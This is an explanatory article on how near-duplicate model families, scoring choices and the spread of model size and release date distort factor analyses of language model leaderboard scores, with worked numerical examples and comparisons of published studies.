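# Methodological artifacts in factor analyses of language model leaderboards

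## What a factor analysis of a leaderboard does

Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods for explaining the correlations among many measurements by a small number of unobserved variables, called factors. It grew out of intelligence testing, where the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the others. He proposed a single general ability, *g*, to account for the pattern. Since 2023 researchers have applied the same methods to large language models, using models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The scores come from leaderboards, which are public tables of many models' scores on the same benchmarks.

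Published estimates of the number of factors behind those scores range from one to eight, partly because researchers sampled different models and used different statistical settings.

### From a table of scores to a factor

The analysis begins with a score matrix with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The researcher standardises each column, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that benchmarks with different scales count equally. The researcher then computes the correlation between every pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means that the standardised scores on the two benchmarks are identical, 0 means that they have no linear relation, and a negative value means that models strong on one benchmark tend to be weak on the other. These correlations form a square table called the correlation matrix, with 1s down the diagonal because each benchmark correlates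 perfectly with itself. When all the other entries are positive, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold.

Principal component analysis (PCA) condenses this matrix by finding the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give more variance. The variance of this sum is the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. The second eigenvalue is the largest variance of any such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many eigenvalues as benchmarks. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues of a four-benchmark matrix add up to 4, and an eigenvalue of 2 represents as much variance as two benchmarks.

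Take four benchmarks that all correlate with one another at 0.7. By symmetry the best weights are equal, and four weights of 1/2 have squares that add up to 1. The variance of the weighted sum is then a quarter of the total of all sixteen entries in the matrix. Four 1s and twelve 0.7s make 12.4, and a quarter of that is 3.1. For any number p of benchmarks that all correlate at the same positive value r, the same reasoning gives

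first eigenvalue = 1 + (p − 1) × r

which for the example is 1 + 3 × 0.7 = 3.1, or 77.5% of the total variance of 4. The other three eigenvalues are 0.3 each.

A loading measures how strongly a benchmark is related to a factor. In PCA, it is the correlation between the benchmark and the weighted sum, and it equals the benchmark's weight times the square root of the eigenvalue, here 1/2 × 1.76 = 0.88. All four benchmarks load positively on this factor, which makes it a general factor.

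A second factor appears when the correlations are uneven. Suppose two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.7, as do two reading benchmarks, but each mathematics benchmark correlates with each reading benchmark at only 0.2. The eigenvalues become 2.1, 1.3, 0.3 and 0.3. The largest still belongs to a general factor, on which every benchmark loads at 0.72, but it now accounts for 52.5% of the variance. The eigenvalue of 1.3 belongs to the second factor, on which the mathematics benchmarks load at 0.57 and the reading benchmarks at −0.57. This factor separates models that are better at mathematics from models that are better at reading.

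Common factor analysis, the main alternative to PCA, models only the variance that benchmarks share. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives the basic equation as x = Lf + e. Here x is the list of one model's benchmark scores, f is the list of that model's unobserved factor scores, L is the table of loadings, and e is the list of errors, one for each benchmark.

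Real leaderboards look much like the example in which everything correlates at 0.7. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed twelve benchmarks with an average rank correlation of 0.79, for which the formula predicts a first eigenvalue of 1 + 11 × 0.79 = 9.69. The actual value was 9.53, or 79.4% of the variance. Human cognitive tests correlate less strongly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts their average correlation at about 0.45 to 0.50, with the general factor accounting for 40 to 50% of the variance in performance. The same paper found an average correlation of 0.73 across language models.

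The correlations alone cannot establish that such a large factor is a single underlying ability. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) borrows psychology's distinction between psychometric *g*, a statistical regularity in the scores, and psychological *g*, a real capacity that causes it. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* illustrates the same problem with two possible worlds that would produce roughly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one separately because customers want all of them.

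### The tables that researchers analyse

The largest studies use data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face ran in two versions for models that anyone can download. Hugging Face counts more than 11,000 models on it since 2023. The company's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* holds about 7,260 rows from the first version, whose benchmarks included HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, and GSM8K, which tests school arithmetic. In June 2024 the company replaced all the benchmarks. Its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that staff wanted reliable scoring and good datasets that had not leaked into training material.

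The second version had six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, on knowledge across many academic subjects
- GPQA, on graduate-level science
- MATH, on competition mathematics
- MuSR, on reasoning over long passages
- BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of 23 varied tasks that earlier models had found difficult
- IFEval, on following explicit instructions

Hugging Face ran every evaluation with the same public software package, so the scores are comparable across models. The leaderboard listed 4,576 models when it closed on 13 March 2025. Kearns counts 64 architectures among them, with sizes from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The leaderboard's creators retired it because its six benchmarks did not cover the reasoning and agentic abilities of newer models.

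A column in a score matrix can represent a whole benchmark, a subtask or a single question. Kearns used only BBH and gave each of 19 subtasks its own column. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used individual questions from all six benchmarks as columns.

Newer studies use smaller tables that also include commercial models. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs every model itself under one procedure. Zhu's July 2026 copy of its table has 548 configurations, each of which is one model at one setting of reasoning effort. Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains another collection, and its index of general capability combines 41 benchmarks on a single scale.

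Both tables have many empty cells, because nobody has run every model on every benchmark. Zhu kept 421 configurations that had enough scores, but the main analysis uses only the 96 that had all twelve. In its analysis of "Claudiness", Epoch AI filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar models. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks from technical reports and outside evaluations, which filled 42% of the cells. The main calculation uses the 19 models that had scores on each of five benchmarks. Both ways of handling gaps affect the result. Dropping incomplete rows limits the sample to models that someone chose to test widely, while filling gaps from similar models builds some of the expected similarity into the data.

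Three more studies complete the comparison. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of this kind and used data from HELM, a large test suite. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon and colleagues, 2025) analysed the widest set of benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis.

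| Study | Sample | Benchmarks | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models | 27 tasks | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 2 (1 general, 1 group) |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models | 44 | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 models | 19 subtasks of one benchmark | 5 |
| Hardy and colleagues | over 4,000 models | 6, by question | 7 (1 general, 6 specific) |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 1 |
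| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models | 10 | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 1 |

The factor counts are not all comparable. Kearns used nearly the same models as Hardy and colleagues, from the same leaderboard, but all five of Kearns's factors lie within BBH, to which Hardy and colleagues assign one specific factor besides the general one. The two studies of Artificial Analysis data both find a single factor, which is somewhat reassuring, although they share a source and many of their benchmarks. Zhu attributes part of the disagreement to the rules researchers use to decide how many factors to keep. The *ADELE technical blog*, from a project on explaining AI performance through the demands of test questions, instead treats the conflict between three factors and one as a sign that the studies did not meet the preconditions of factor analysis. One such precondition is a set of tests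 broad enough to cover the relevant abilities, and psychologists spent decades assembling such a set for people.

### What counts as an artifact

An artifact is a feature of the factor solution that comes from the choice of models, the scoring or the statistical settings. It would change with them even if every model's abilities stayed the same. The feature may be the number of factors, the size of the general factor or which benchmarks load together.

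The scoring software for the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard treated a colon as the end of an answer on GSM8K, which Hugging Face acknowledges unfairly lowered the scores of many wordy models. GSM8K scores therefore partly reflected wordiness, and they would have correlated for that reason with any other benchmark that penalised long answers. Statistical settings can matter as much as scoring. In a three-factor solution, Zhu's first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared when calculated with ordinary correlations, and 94.5% when calculated with rank correlations on the same scores.

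The choice of models affects the correlations between benchmarks by setting the range of ability in the sample. Epoch AI, which found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks, warns that benchmarks whose scores span many years of releases will tend to correlate more strongly. Models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test.

Every correlation depends on the sample behind it, so one could object that the definition is too broad. A general factor that accounts for 80% of the variance in one leaderboard is a correct description of that leaderboard. But if a researcher uses it to make a claim about how abilities are organised in language models in general, it matters whether another reasonable list of models, scored in another reasonable way, would have given the same result.

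### Why people raise the problem less

Psychologists can name a population, such as the adults of a country, and draw people from it. Most people in such a sample have no connection with one another, and nobody made them to pass the tests. The results have also held up across samples and tests. Krakauer cites 2004 work by Johnson and colleagues in which general factors from separately constructed test batteries correlated above 0.95. Human samples can still mislead. For instance, a researcher who tests only university students sees a narrow range of ability, but the result can be checked against a wider population.

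It is much less clear what the population of language models would be. Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are light modifications, blends or compressed copies of a few original models. Hardy and colleagues point out that such entries are not independent draws, make estimates look more precise than they are, and pull the factor structure toward the largest families of related models. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing those that were too similar to others or no longer available.

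Selection adds to the difficulty because, as Kearns notes, companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, which would keep the failures off leaderboards. Developers also build each model to improve on the last, and they know which benchmarks the public will look at. Krakauer describes a feedback loop with no counterpart in human testing, in which benchmark designers respond to what models can do and laboratories then optimise against the benchmarks. Models also train on overlapping internet text, which could make their scores rise and fall together without any shared mechanism of reasoning.

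Kearns adds that models have known design parameters, above all size, that strongly affect performance on most tasks. Human intelligence research has no close equivalent. A factor analyst who ignores size may extract a factor that mostly reflects size.

### What two groups do to a correlation

Several of these problems arise because a sample contains a group of models that differs from the rest on average. This difference changes the correlations across the whole sample, even if nothing changes within either group.

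Let the group make up a share c of the sample. On benchmark 1 its average score is higher than that of the remaining models by d1, and on benchmark 2 by d2; a negative value means that the group scores lower. The covariance of the two benchmarks is the average, over all models, of the product of each model's two deviations from the overall means. (Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation.)

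If the remaining models average m1 on benchmark 1, the overall mean is m1 + c × d1. The group's own mean therefore lies (1 − c) × d1 above the overall mean, and the mean of the remaining models lies c × d1 below it. The same holds on benchmark 2 with d2. Each model's deviation from the overall mean splits into its deviation from the mean of its own group and the deviation of that group mean from the overall mean. When one multiplies out and averages, the mixed terms vanish, because deviations from a group's own mean average zero. The products of the group means' deviations leave

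c × (1 − c)² × d1 × d2 + (1 − c) × c² × d1 × d2 = c(1 − c) × d1 × d2

since (1 − c) + c = 1. The full result is

covariance = c × (covariance within the group) + (1 − c) × (covariance within the rest) + c(1 − c) × d1 × d2

so the overall covariance is the weighted average of the within-group covariances plus a term for the gap between the groups. Putting the same benchmark in both places gives its variance, with d1² in the last term.

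The gap term can produce a general factor by itself. Suppose the two groups are equally large and one scores 2 points higher than the other on each of four benchmarks. Suppose also that within each group, the benchmarks are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. In the pooled data, each covariance is then 0.25 × 2 × 2 = 1, each variance is 1 + 1 = 2, and every correlation is 0.5. The first eigenvalue is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, or 62.5% of the variance. A gap of about 3.06 points would raise every correlation to 0.7, the value in the opening example.

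The product c(1 − c) is largest, at 0.25, when the groups are equal in size, and falls to 0.09 when one group is a tenth of the sample. In the example with the 2-point gap, this change lowers the correlations from 0.5 to 0.26.

When d1 and d2 have opposite signs, the gap term is negative and can hide a relation that exists in both groups. Suppose two benchmarks again have variances of 1 and correlate at 0.7 within each of two equal groups, but one group scores 2 points higher on benchmark 1 and 2 points lower on benchmark 2. The overall covariance is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 and the correlation is −0.15. If the researcher cuts that group to a tenth of the sample, the correlation becomes 0.25, although the remaining models' scores are unchanged.

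## Near-duplicate models and model families

Anyone can download an open language model, change it slightly and submit the result to a public leaderboard. The new entry is a near-duplicate of the original, and models that descend from the same pretrained weights form a model family. Families create false precision and also shift correlations, and these two effects have to be calculated separately.

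### How copies fill an open leaderboard

Most near-duplicates are fine-tunes, merges, quantised copies or re-uploads. A fine-tune is a model trained further, usually on a small dataset. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them, and needs no training. A quantised copy stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. A re-upload is an existing model under a new name or account.

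Hugging Face's *Dedup redundant entries*, a discussion thread about the Open LLM Leaderboard, began when a user noticed that three entries for Meta's llama-65 had exactly the same score on every benchmark. Another user replied that identical scores and similar names do not prove that two entries are the same model, and gave the example of an entry described as a merge of llama-30b with a second component. Its weights presumably differed from those of plain llama-30b. Staff responded by adding each model's sha, a code that identifies a particular version of the files, to the extended view of the table.

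Merges caused more trouble, and Hugging Face hid them from the leaderboard's default view. gate369, whose own merges had reached first place several times, objected in *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults* that the setting put merges in the same category as flagged and deleted models. Staff answered that they could rarely trace a merge's ancestry, whereas they knew a fine-tune's base model and tuning data. The leaderboard had come to include "merges of merges of merges of deleted models", and staff often saw merges of models that had all been fine-tuned on almost the same dataset. Merges could also inherit contamination without their makers knowing. Another commenter in the thread estimated that hundreds of merges of Mistral 7B, a small model, ranked above much larger models that were clearly better in use.

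Hiding merges works only if people label them. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, fblgit complained that some submitters had declared their models "non-merged" although the models were described as merges on their own pages, and that several of these were in the top 50. Staff replied that they had asked people to tag merges and would flag the cases that users reported. Hiding merges in the default view also made no difference to a researcher who analysed every row of the table.

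The second version of the leaderboard was just as crowded with related models. Hardy and colleagues analysed 4,287 submissions to it, which came from 714 accounts. Their broadest grouping sorts these submissions into only 54 model families, an average of about 79 per family.

### Fewer independent models than rows

Suppose a sample has n models, grouped into families of m models each. Scores of two models from the same family have correlation ρ, and scores of models from different families are uncorrelated. Then ρ is also the share of the variance in scores that lies between families.

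If each score has a variance of 1, the sum of one family's scores has a variance of m + m(m − 1)ρ, because it contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances. Adding up all n/m families gives n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average score, (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/n. With independent models it would be 1/n. The sample therefore carries as much information about the average as a smaller number of independent models:

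effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

This is Kish's formula, after the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Survey researchers use it when they interview several people from the same neighbourhood.

For 600 models in 30 families of 20 with ρ = 0.9, the denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.9 = 18.1, and the effective sample size is about 33. Doubling every family to 40 members would increase the table to 1,200 rows but leave the effective sample size at about 33.

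The difference affects precision. A correlation of 0.7 among 600 independent models has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.66 to 0.74. With 33 models, the interval is 0.47 to 0.84. The difference can also affect the number of factors, because some rules keep a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds what random data of the same size would produce. With twelve benchmarks, the largest eigenvalue of pure noise averages about 1.2 for 600 models and a little over 2 for 33. An eigenvalue of 1.6 would therefore count as a second factor with 600 models but not with 33.

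Kish's formula is exact for an average when families are equal, but only a rough guide for a correlation. A correlation depends on the products of models' scores on two benchmarks, and these products can be less alike within a family than the scores themselves. If the two benchmarks are uncorrelated, the products for two models in the same family correlate at ρ², which should replace ρ in the formula. This raises the effective sample size only from 33 to 37 when ρ = 0.9, but from 57 to 104 when ρ = 0.5.

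Biologists have the same problem when they compare related species. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (Bartoszek, 2018) gives a version of the formula for any pattern of relatedness, which inverts the matrix of correlations between species and adds up all the entries of the inverse. For equal families, it gives the same result as Kish's formula. By this measure, 49 mammal species have an effective sample size of about six.

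Bartoszek also proposes a measure that adds up the part of each species' value that can't be predicted from the other species. For the 600 models above, it gives about 64, almost twice Kish's figure. The two differ because Kish's measures how much information the sample gives about the average, while this one measures how much independent variation the sample contains. A leaderboard therefore has no single "true" effective sample size, and a reported figure means little unless the researcher says what it is for.

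### Which way a copied family moves the correlations

A smaller effective sample size makes a correlation less certain but does not bias it. The bias comes from where the copied family's scores lie relative to the other models' scores, and the two-group formula in the previous section gives its direction.

Suppose two benchmarks are uncorrelated across a sample of models, each with a variance of 1, and clones of one model then replace half the sample. The clones have identical scores, so the variances and covariance among them are zero. If they score 2 points above the other models' average on both benchmarks, the overall covariance is 0.25 × 2 × 2 = 1. Each variance is 0.5 × 1 + 1 = 1.5, so the correlation rises from 0 to 1/1.5 = 0.67. If the clones instead score 2 points above that average on one benchmark and 2 points below it on the other, the correlation is −0.67. If they score at the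 average on both, the correlation stays at 0.

The same calculation works when the other models' scores are already correlated:

| Clones' position relative to the other models | Correlation if the others correlate at 0 | Correlation if the others correlate at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 above on both benchmarks | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 2 above on one, average on the other | 0 | 0.40 |
| average on both | 0 | 0.70 |
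| 2 above on one, 2 below on the other | −0.67 | −0.43 |

Near-duplicates can therefore strengthen a general factor, weaken it or leave it unchanged. A sample that is half clones is an extreme case, but even at a tenth of the sample, the clones in the first row would raise the correlation from 0 to 0.29.

On open leaderboards, there is some reason to expect an upward bias in the correlations between benchmarks. People mostly fine-tune and merge models that are already good, so large families tend to score above average on many benchmarks at once. Groups of failed uploads also raise the correlations, because they score poorly on every benchmark. One user in the thread about redundant entries pointed to several "delta" models near the bottom of the leaderboard. These files hold only the differences from a base model and do not work until someone adds the base model's weights.

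### From 1,232 models to 591

*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023), the first large factor analysis of the Open LLM Leaderboard, used all 1,232 models listed at the time without removing copies. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.84, and a single factor accounted for 85% of the variance.

The paper lists general-factor scores for 25 randomly chosen models. All eleven with above-average scores descend from Meta's Llama models, although only three have "llama" in their names. At least two other Llama descendants score below average, so the family's members are not near-identical. Still, a family that makes up most of the upper half of the table can raise correlations.

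Ilić supports the result with a replication and a stability check. The replication used the leaderboard for GLUE, an older set of language-understanding tests, where a single factor also accounted for 85% of the variance among 88 models. For the stability check, Ilić drew 20 benchmarks at random, split them into two sets of ten, and calculated each model's general-factor score from each set. Over 100 repetitions, the two scores correlated at 0.99 on average. This shows that the factor does not depend on a particular choice of benchmarks, but the check cannot detect an effect of near-duplicates because every repetition used the same 1,232 models. The GLUE analysis also included every listed model.

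Ilić and Gignac took up the problem a year later. They acknowledged that critics might see many of the models as too similar to count as separate cases, which could inflate the correlations. Starting with 3,862 models, they removed near-duplicates in three ways:

- by score, using DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points lying close together
- by their own judgement
- by name, treating two models as duplicates if they had the same number of parameters and names no more than 20 edits apart, where an edit adds, deletes or replaces one character

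The resulting samples had 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models. In the smallest, the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

It is tempting to read the fall from 85% to 65.6% as the effect of removing copies. However, the two studies also differ in other respects:

- Ilić used 22 tests, 19 of them subject tests from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ilić and Gignac used twelve, including the GSM8K arithmetic problems.
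- The first study used rank correlations and the second ordinary ones.
- The leaderboard had changed in the meantime, as developers released new models.
- The second study used a bifactor model, in which a separate factor for knowledge and reading takes up some of the shared variance.

By a rough estimate, the choice of factor model accounts for about 7 of the 19 points. If all benchmarks correlate at r, a single common factor accounts for a share r of the variance. The average correlation in the 591-model sample was 0.73, so one factor would have accounted for about 73%. The other 12 points reflect the change in tests, the type of correlation, the newer models and the removal of near-duplicates, and the two headline figures are not enough to separate these effects.

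Comparing the three samples within the 2024 study is cleaner because the tests and method stay the same. Ilić and Gignac's main defence is that all three samples led to the same conclusions. They add that models differ in many ways besides architecture and size, such as training time and how they split text into tokens. They regard the 591 models as roughly the set of distinct models available in early 2024.

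How much the agreement proves depends on whether the filters removed relatives. Suppose a filter removes 85% of every family, the same proportion that the strictest filter removed from its sample as a whole. The 600 models in 30 families of 20 become 90 models in 30 families of three. The effective sample size hardly changes, from 33 to 90/2.8 = 32. Each family's share of the sample stays the same, so any bias in the correlations remains, and the samples would agree whether or not families had inflated the general factor.

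### Do names and scores identify relatives?

A model's name is weak evidence of its ancestry. Two names of 20 characters or fewer are never more than 20 edits apart, so the name rule treats any two short-named models with the same number of parameters as duplicates, even if different companies trained them from scratch. The rule also misses related models. NeuralHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B and H4rmoniousAnthea both descend from Mistral 7B, but the rule would keep both because their names are more than 20 edits apart.

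Clustering by score has the opposite weakness, because when one factor dominates a leaderboard, models of similar overall ability have similar scores on every benchmark. A clustering algorithm will group them together whether or not they are related. A fine-tune that gains a lot on one benchmark can also have scores far from its parent's. Filtering by score also means choosing the sample using the same scores that the factor analysis is supposed to explain. The real filters probably did better than the proportional one above, since many fine-tunes keep part of the parent's name and score close to it, but neither method identifies shared weights.

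Comparing what the models write is more direct. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) borrowed a method that geneticists use to measure the distance between populations. They had each model continue 128 short text openings 32 times each, then compared the first four characters of the continuations. Similarity reaches its maximum of 1 when two models produce the same continuations with the same frequencies, and distance is the negative logarithm of similarity. The method needs no access to a model's weights, and they applied it to 111 open and 45 closed models.

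Yax and colleagues tested their distances on five descendants of Mistral 7B whose makers had published their ancestry, including NeuralHermes and H4rmoniousAnthea. The distances reproduced the known family tree. In the larger set, the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom families formed clear groups, but the Falcon, OPT and Pythia families were partly mixed together. They attribute this mixing to training on versions of the same Common Crawl web data. The distances therefore reflect shared data as well as shared weights. That may be an advantage here, because models that learned from the same text are not fully independent either.

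The method has its own problems. A family tree in biology assumes that common ancestors are extinct, whereas Mistral 7B is still on the leaderboard beside its descendants. Chat services add hidden text to each prompt, which distorts the comparison for many closed models. The distances also partly measure ability. Yax and colleagues used them to predict benchmark scores for model families left out of the fitting, and the predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.68 on average. Removing models with similar outputs will therefore also remove some unrelated models that are equally good. Still, unlike Ilić and Gignac's filters, these distances have passed a test against known ancestry.

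### How much of the variance comes from the uploader

Hardy and colleagues use the term pseudo-replication for treating related submissions as if they were independent. They estimated how much of the variation in scores is associated with different kinds of relatedness, rather than deleting models. Their statistical model splits each score into an overall average, contributions from four groupings and their combinations, and a remainder.

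| Grouping | What it records | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | which of the six tests produced the score | 43.1% |
| Contributor | the uploading account, and whether the model and its base model are still available | 8.6% |
| Architecture | the base architecture and its generation | 4.2% |
| Deployment | base or chat model, merging, numerical precision and similar choices | 1.9% |

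The benchmark share is large because some tests are harder than others. Among the remaining factors, the uploader's account explains about twice as much of the variation in scores as the architecture does, but the size of this gap is uncertain. When Hardy and colleagues left out the combinations, the shares became 13.8% for the uploader's account and 10.1% for architecture. A second estimate gave overlapping ranges of 3 to 13% for the account and 2 to 10% for architecture. The order of the shares was the same in every version.

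The published variance shares also give a rough estimate of ρ in Kish's formula. Within any one benchmark, differences in difficulty between benchmarks drop out, leaving 57% of the total variance. Two submissions that share only an architecture have in common the architecture component and its combination with the benchmark, together 7.1%, so ρ is 7.1/57, or about 0.12. Two submissions that also share an account and a deployment type have everything in common except the 15% remainder, so ρ is 42/57, or about 0.74. In the example with 30 families of 20, the effective sample size is about 178 with the first value and about 40 with the second.

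The value of ρ therefore depends heavily on what counts as a family. An architecture label covers models of very different sizes, whose scores are far apart, and this keeps ρ low. Models that share pretrained weights are usually the same size, so their ρ is probably closer to the higher value.

Hardy and colleagues caution against treating the contributor share as noise. People who upload models use different training data, amounts of computing power and tuning recipes, which produce real differences in ability. This share is noise only for someone who wants to know what architecture explains. It also doesn't measure the uploader's skill, because it mixes account names with records of missing or deleted models.

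They then ranked the models by a general-factor score that corrected for contributor, size and deployment. Across the whole leaderboard, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.86. Only one model from the original top 1% (about 43 models) stayed there, compared with 64% of the models in the bottom 1%. The reshuffle at the top cannot be attributed to near-duplicates alone, because the new score also corrects for other things and leaves out skills specific to one benchmark. Still, the corrections greatly change the highest ranks while largely preserving the broad order of models.

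This partly supports the general factor, which remained clearly visible in an analysis that allowed for contributors. But Hardy and colleagues corrected for contributors only in the later steps. When they compared possible factor structures, they resampled the questions and treated the submissions as independent, so that comparison, like Ilić's stability check, cannot show whether related submissions affected the result.

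### When siblings make the same mistakes

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) provides another measure of similarity within families. It examines what happens when a developer privately tests several variants of a model and submits only the best. Meta, for example, tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on another leaderboard before one release. The best score exaggerates the model's ability more when the variants' chance errors are more independent.

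If each benchmark had a fresh set of questions of the same kind, a model's score would move up or down by chance, because some sets would suit it better than others. Yang and Chen calculated the correlation between these chance movements for pairs of models from the same family. They used the answers of 395 models to 28,659 questions on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and identified 12 families of three to eight models. The average correlation within a family ranged from 0.658 to 0.855, with a median of 0.707, compared with about 0.5 for models from different providers. For 45 families on the second version, using MMLU-Pro alone, the median was 0.746.

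These figures describe how scores vary with the choice of questions. The ρ in Kish's formula is the share of the variation between models that lies between families, so 0.707 is not a suitable value for it. The variation between models is also much larger. On a test with 14,042 questions, the size of MMLU, the choice of questions typically moves a score of 50% by about 0.4 percentage points. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the standard deviation between models was about 20 points on the knowledge tests drawn from MMLU.

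The correlations also depend on how one combines the questions. Yang and Chen fine-tuned five versions of a small Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K. The correlation between versions was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, but 0.46 when they averaged the two benchmark scores. GSM8K has only 1,319 questions, so its score is more subject to chance and contributes 91% of the chance variation in the average. The versions also agreed much less on GSM8K than on MMLU. When Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the correlation for the average rose to 0.92.

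The work is most relevant to factor analyses that use single questions as columns, as Hardy and colleagues did. Models from the same family tend to get the same questions right and wrong. If the models in a large family happen to answer two unrelated questions correctly and most other models miss both, the two columns will correlate even though the questions don't require a common skill.

### A factor that picks out one developer

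Families can also create a second factor. In the opening example, the four benchmarks all correlate at 0.7, and the eigenvalues are 3.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. Suppose a fifth of the sample consists of clones that score 1.5 points above the other models' average on two mathematics benchmarks and 1.5 points below it on the other two, which test reading. The two-group formula gives each benchmark a variance of 0.8 + 0.16 × 2.25 = 1.16. The covariance is 0.56 + 0.36 = 0.92 within each pair and 0.56 − 0.36 = 0.20 between the pairs. The correlations become 0.79 within pairs and 0.17 between them, and the eigenvalues become 2.14, 1.45, 0.21 and 0.21.

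The second eigenvalue has risen from 0.3 to 1.45, so a researcher would probably report separate factors for mathematics and reading. But the two skills are as closely related as before among the other four-fifths of the models.

Epoch AI found something similar in a real table, although the models were not copies. The first component of its PCA accounted for about half the variance and had positive weights on the benchmarks. The second was only "borderline significant" when compared with random data. Its largest positive weights were on agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out tasks such as operating a computer, and its largest negative weights were on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI named this component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

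The top five include two versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 released a few months apart, and the bottom five include two versions of GPT-4o. Epoch AI had already removed one kind of near-duplicate by keeping only each model's best score across reasoning settings, whereas Zhu's 96 configurations can include the same model at several settings. But Epoch AI also filled gaps using the five most similar models, which may have strengthened the pattern, because for a Claude model these could easily be other Claude models.

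Epoch AI interprets the component as reflecting Anthropic's priorities, since the company has concentrated on agentic coding and its models were less exceptional at advanced mathematics. If so, "Claudiness" is a real difference between developers, but it doesn't establish that agentic and visual skills are opposite ends of a dimension in language models generally. Removing the Claude models could test this by showing whether the same benchmarks still separate among the rest.

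## Spread in model size and release date

Many leaderboards list very small models next to very large ones, and some tables cover models released more than six years apart. Both kinds of spread widen the range of ability in the sample, which strengthens the correlations among benchmarks and enlarges the general factor.

### How the range of models changes the correlations

Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of a common quantity, which is the same on every benchmark, and an independent part, which differs from one benchmark to the next. Across the sample, the common quantity has a variance of v and each independent part has a variance of 1. Two benchmarks share only the common quantity, so their covariance is v. Each benchmark has a variance of v + 1, which gives

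correlation = v / (v + 1)

In a wide sample with v = 4, every correlation between benchmarks is 0.8. With five benchmarks, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, or 84% of the variance. In a narrow sample with v = 0.25, every correlation is 0.2, and the first eigenvalue is 1.8, or 36%. The benchmarks are the same in both samples, and only the standard deviation of the common quantity differs (2 in the wide sample and 0.5 in the narrow one).

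The spread of release dates can easily produce a difference this large. If the common quantity rises by 2 units a year and releases are spread evenly over T years, its variance v is (2T)²/12. A table covering three and a half years then has a v of about 4, and one covering ten and a half months has a v of about 0.25.

The range also affects how many factors a researcher finds. Suppose there are two mathematics benchmarks and two reading benchmarks, and half the variance of each benchmark's independent part is shared with the other benchmark on the same subject. In a wide sample with v = 4, the correlation is 0.9 within a subject and 0.8 between subjects, and the eigenvalues are 3.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. In a narrow sample with v = 0.25, the correlations are 0.6 and 0.2, and the eigenvalues are 2.0, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4. A researcher would report one factor from the wide sample and probably two from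 the narrow one.

The benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection cover very different ranges of models. METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task a model can complete, has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, and Epoch AI notes that benchmarks might rank some models differently within such a short window. Across the collection, the median correlation between two benchmarks is 0.79 if they are in the same category and 0.68 if they are not. This gap is about as small as the one in the wide sample above.

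In the "contingent" world that Epoch AI describes, the common quantity could be the release date rather than an ability. However, a narrow sample is not necessarily more accurate. If a general ability exists, a sample of nearly equal models will hide it, just as height seems to matter little in basketball if one looks only at professional players.

### Removing the effect of size from 4,395 models

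Kearns tested how much of the correlation among benchmarks comes from model size. The public table of the Open LLM Leaderboard gives only one BBH score per model, so Kearns calculated the subtask scores from the raw results. Kearns dropped 181 of the 4,576 models because their results were incomplete, after finding no relation between the gaps and size, date or overall performance. Four of the 23 BBH tasks lacked scores for some models, which left 19 subtasks with 146 to 750 questions each. All the questions are multiple-choice, and the software counts the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so no model could lose points by failing to answer.

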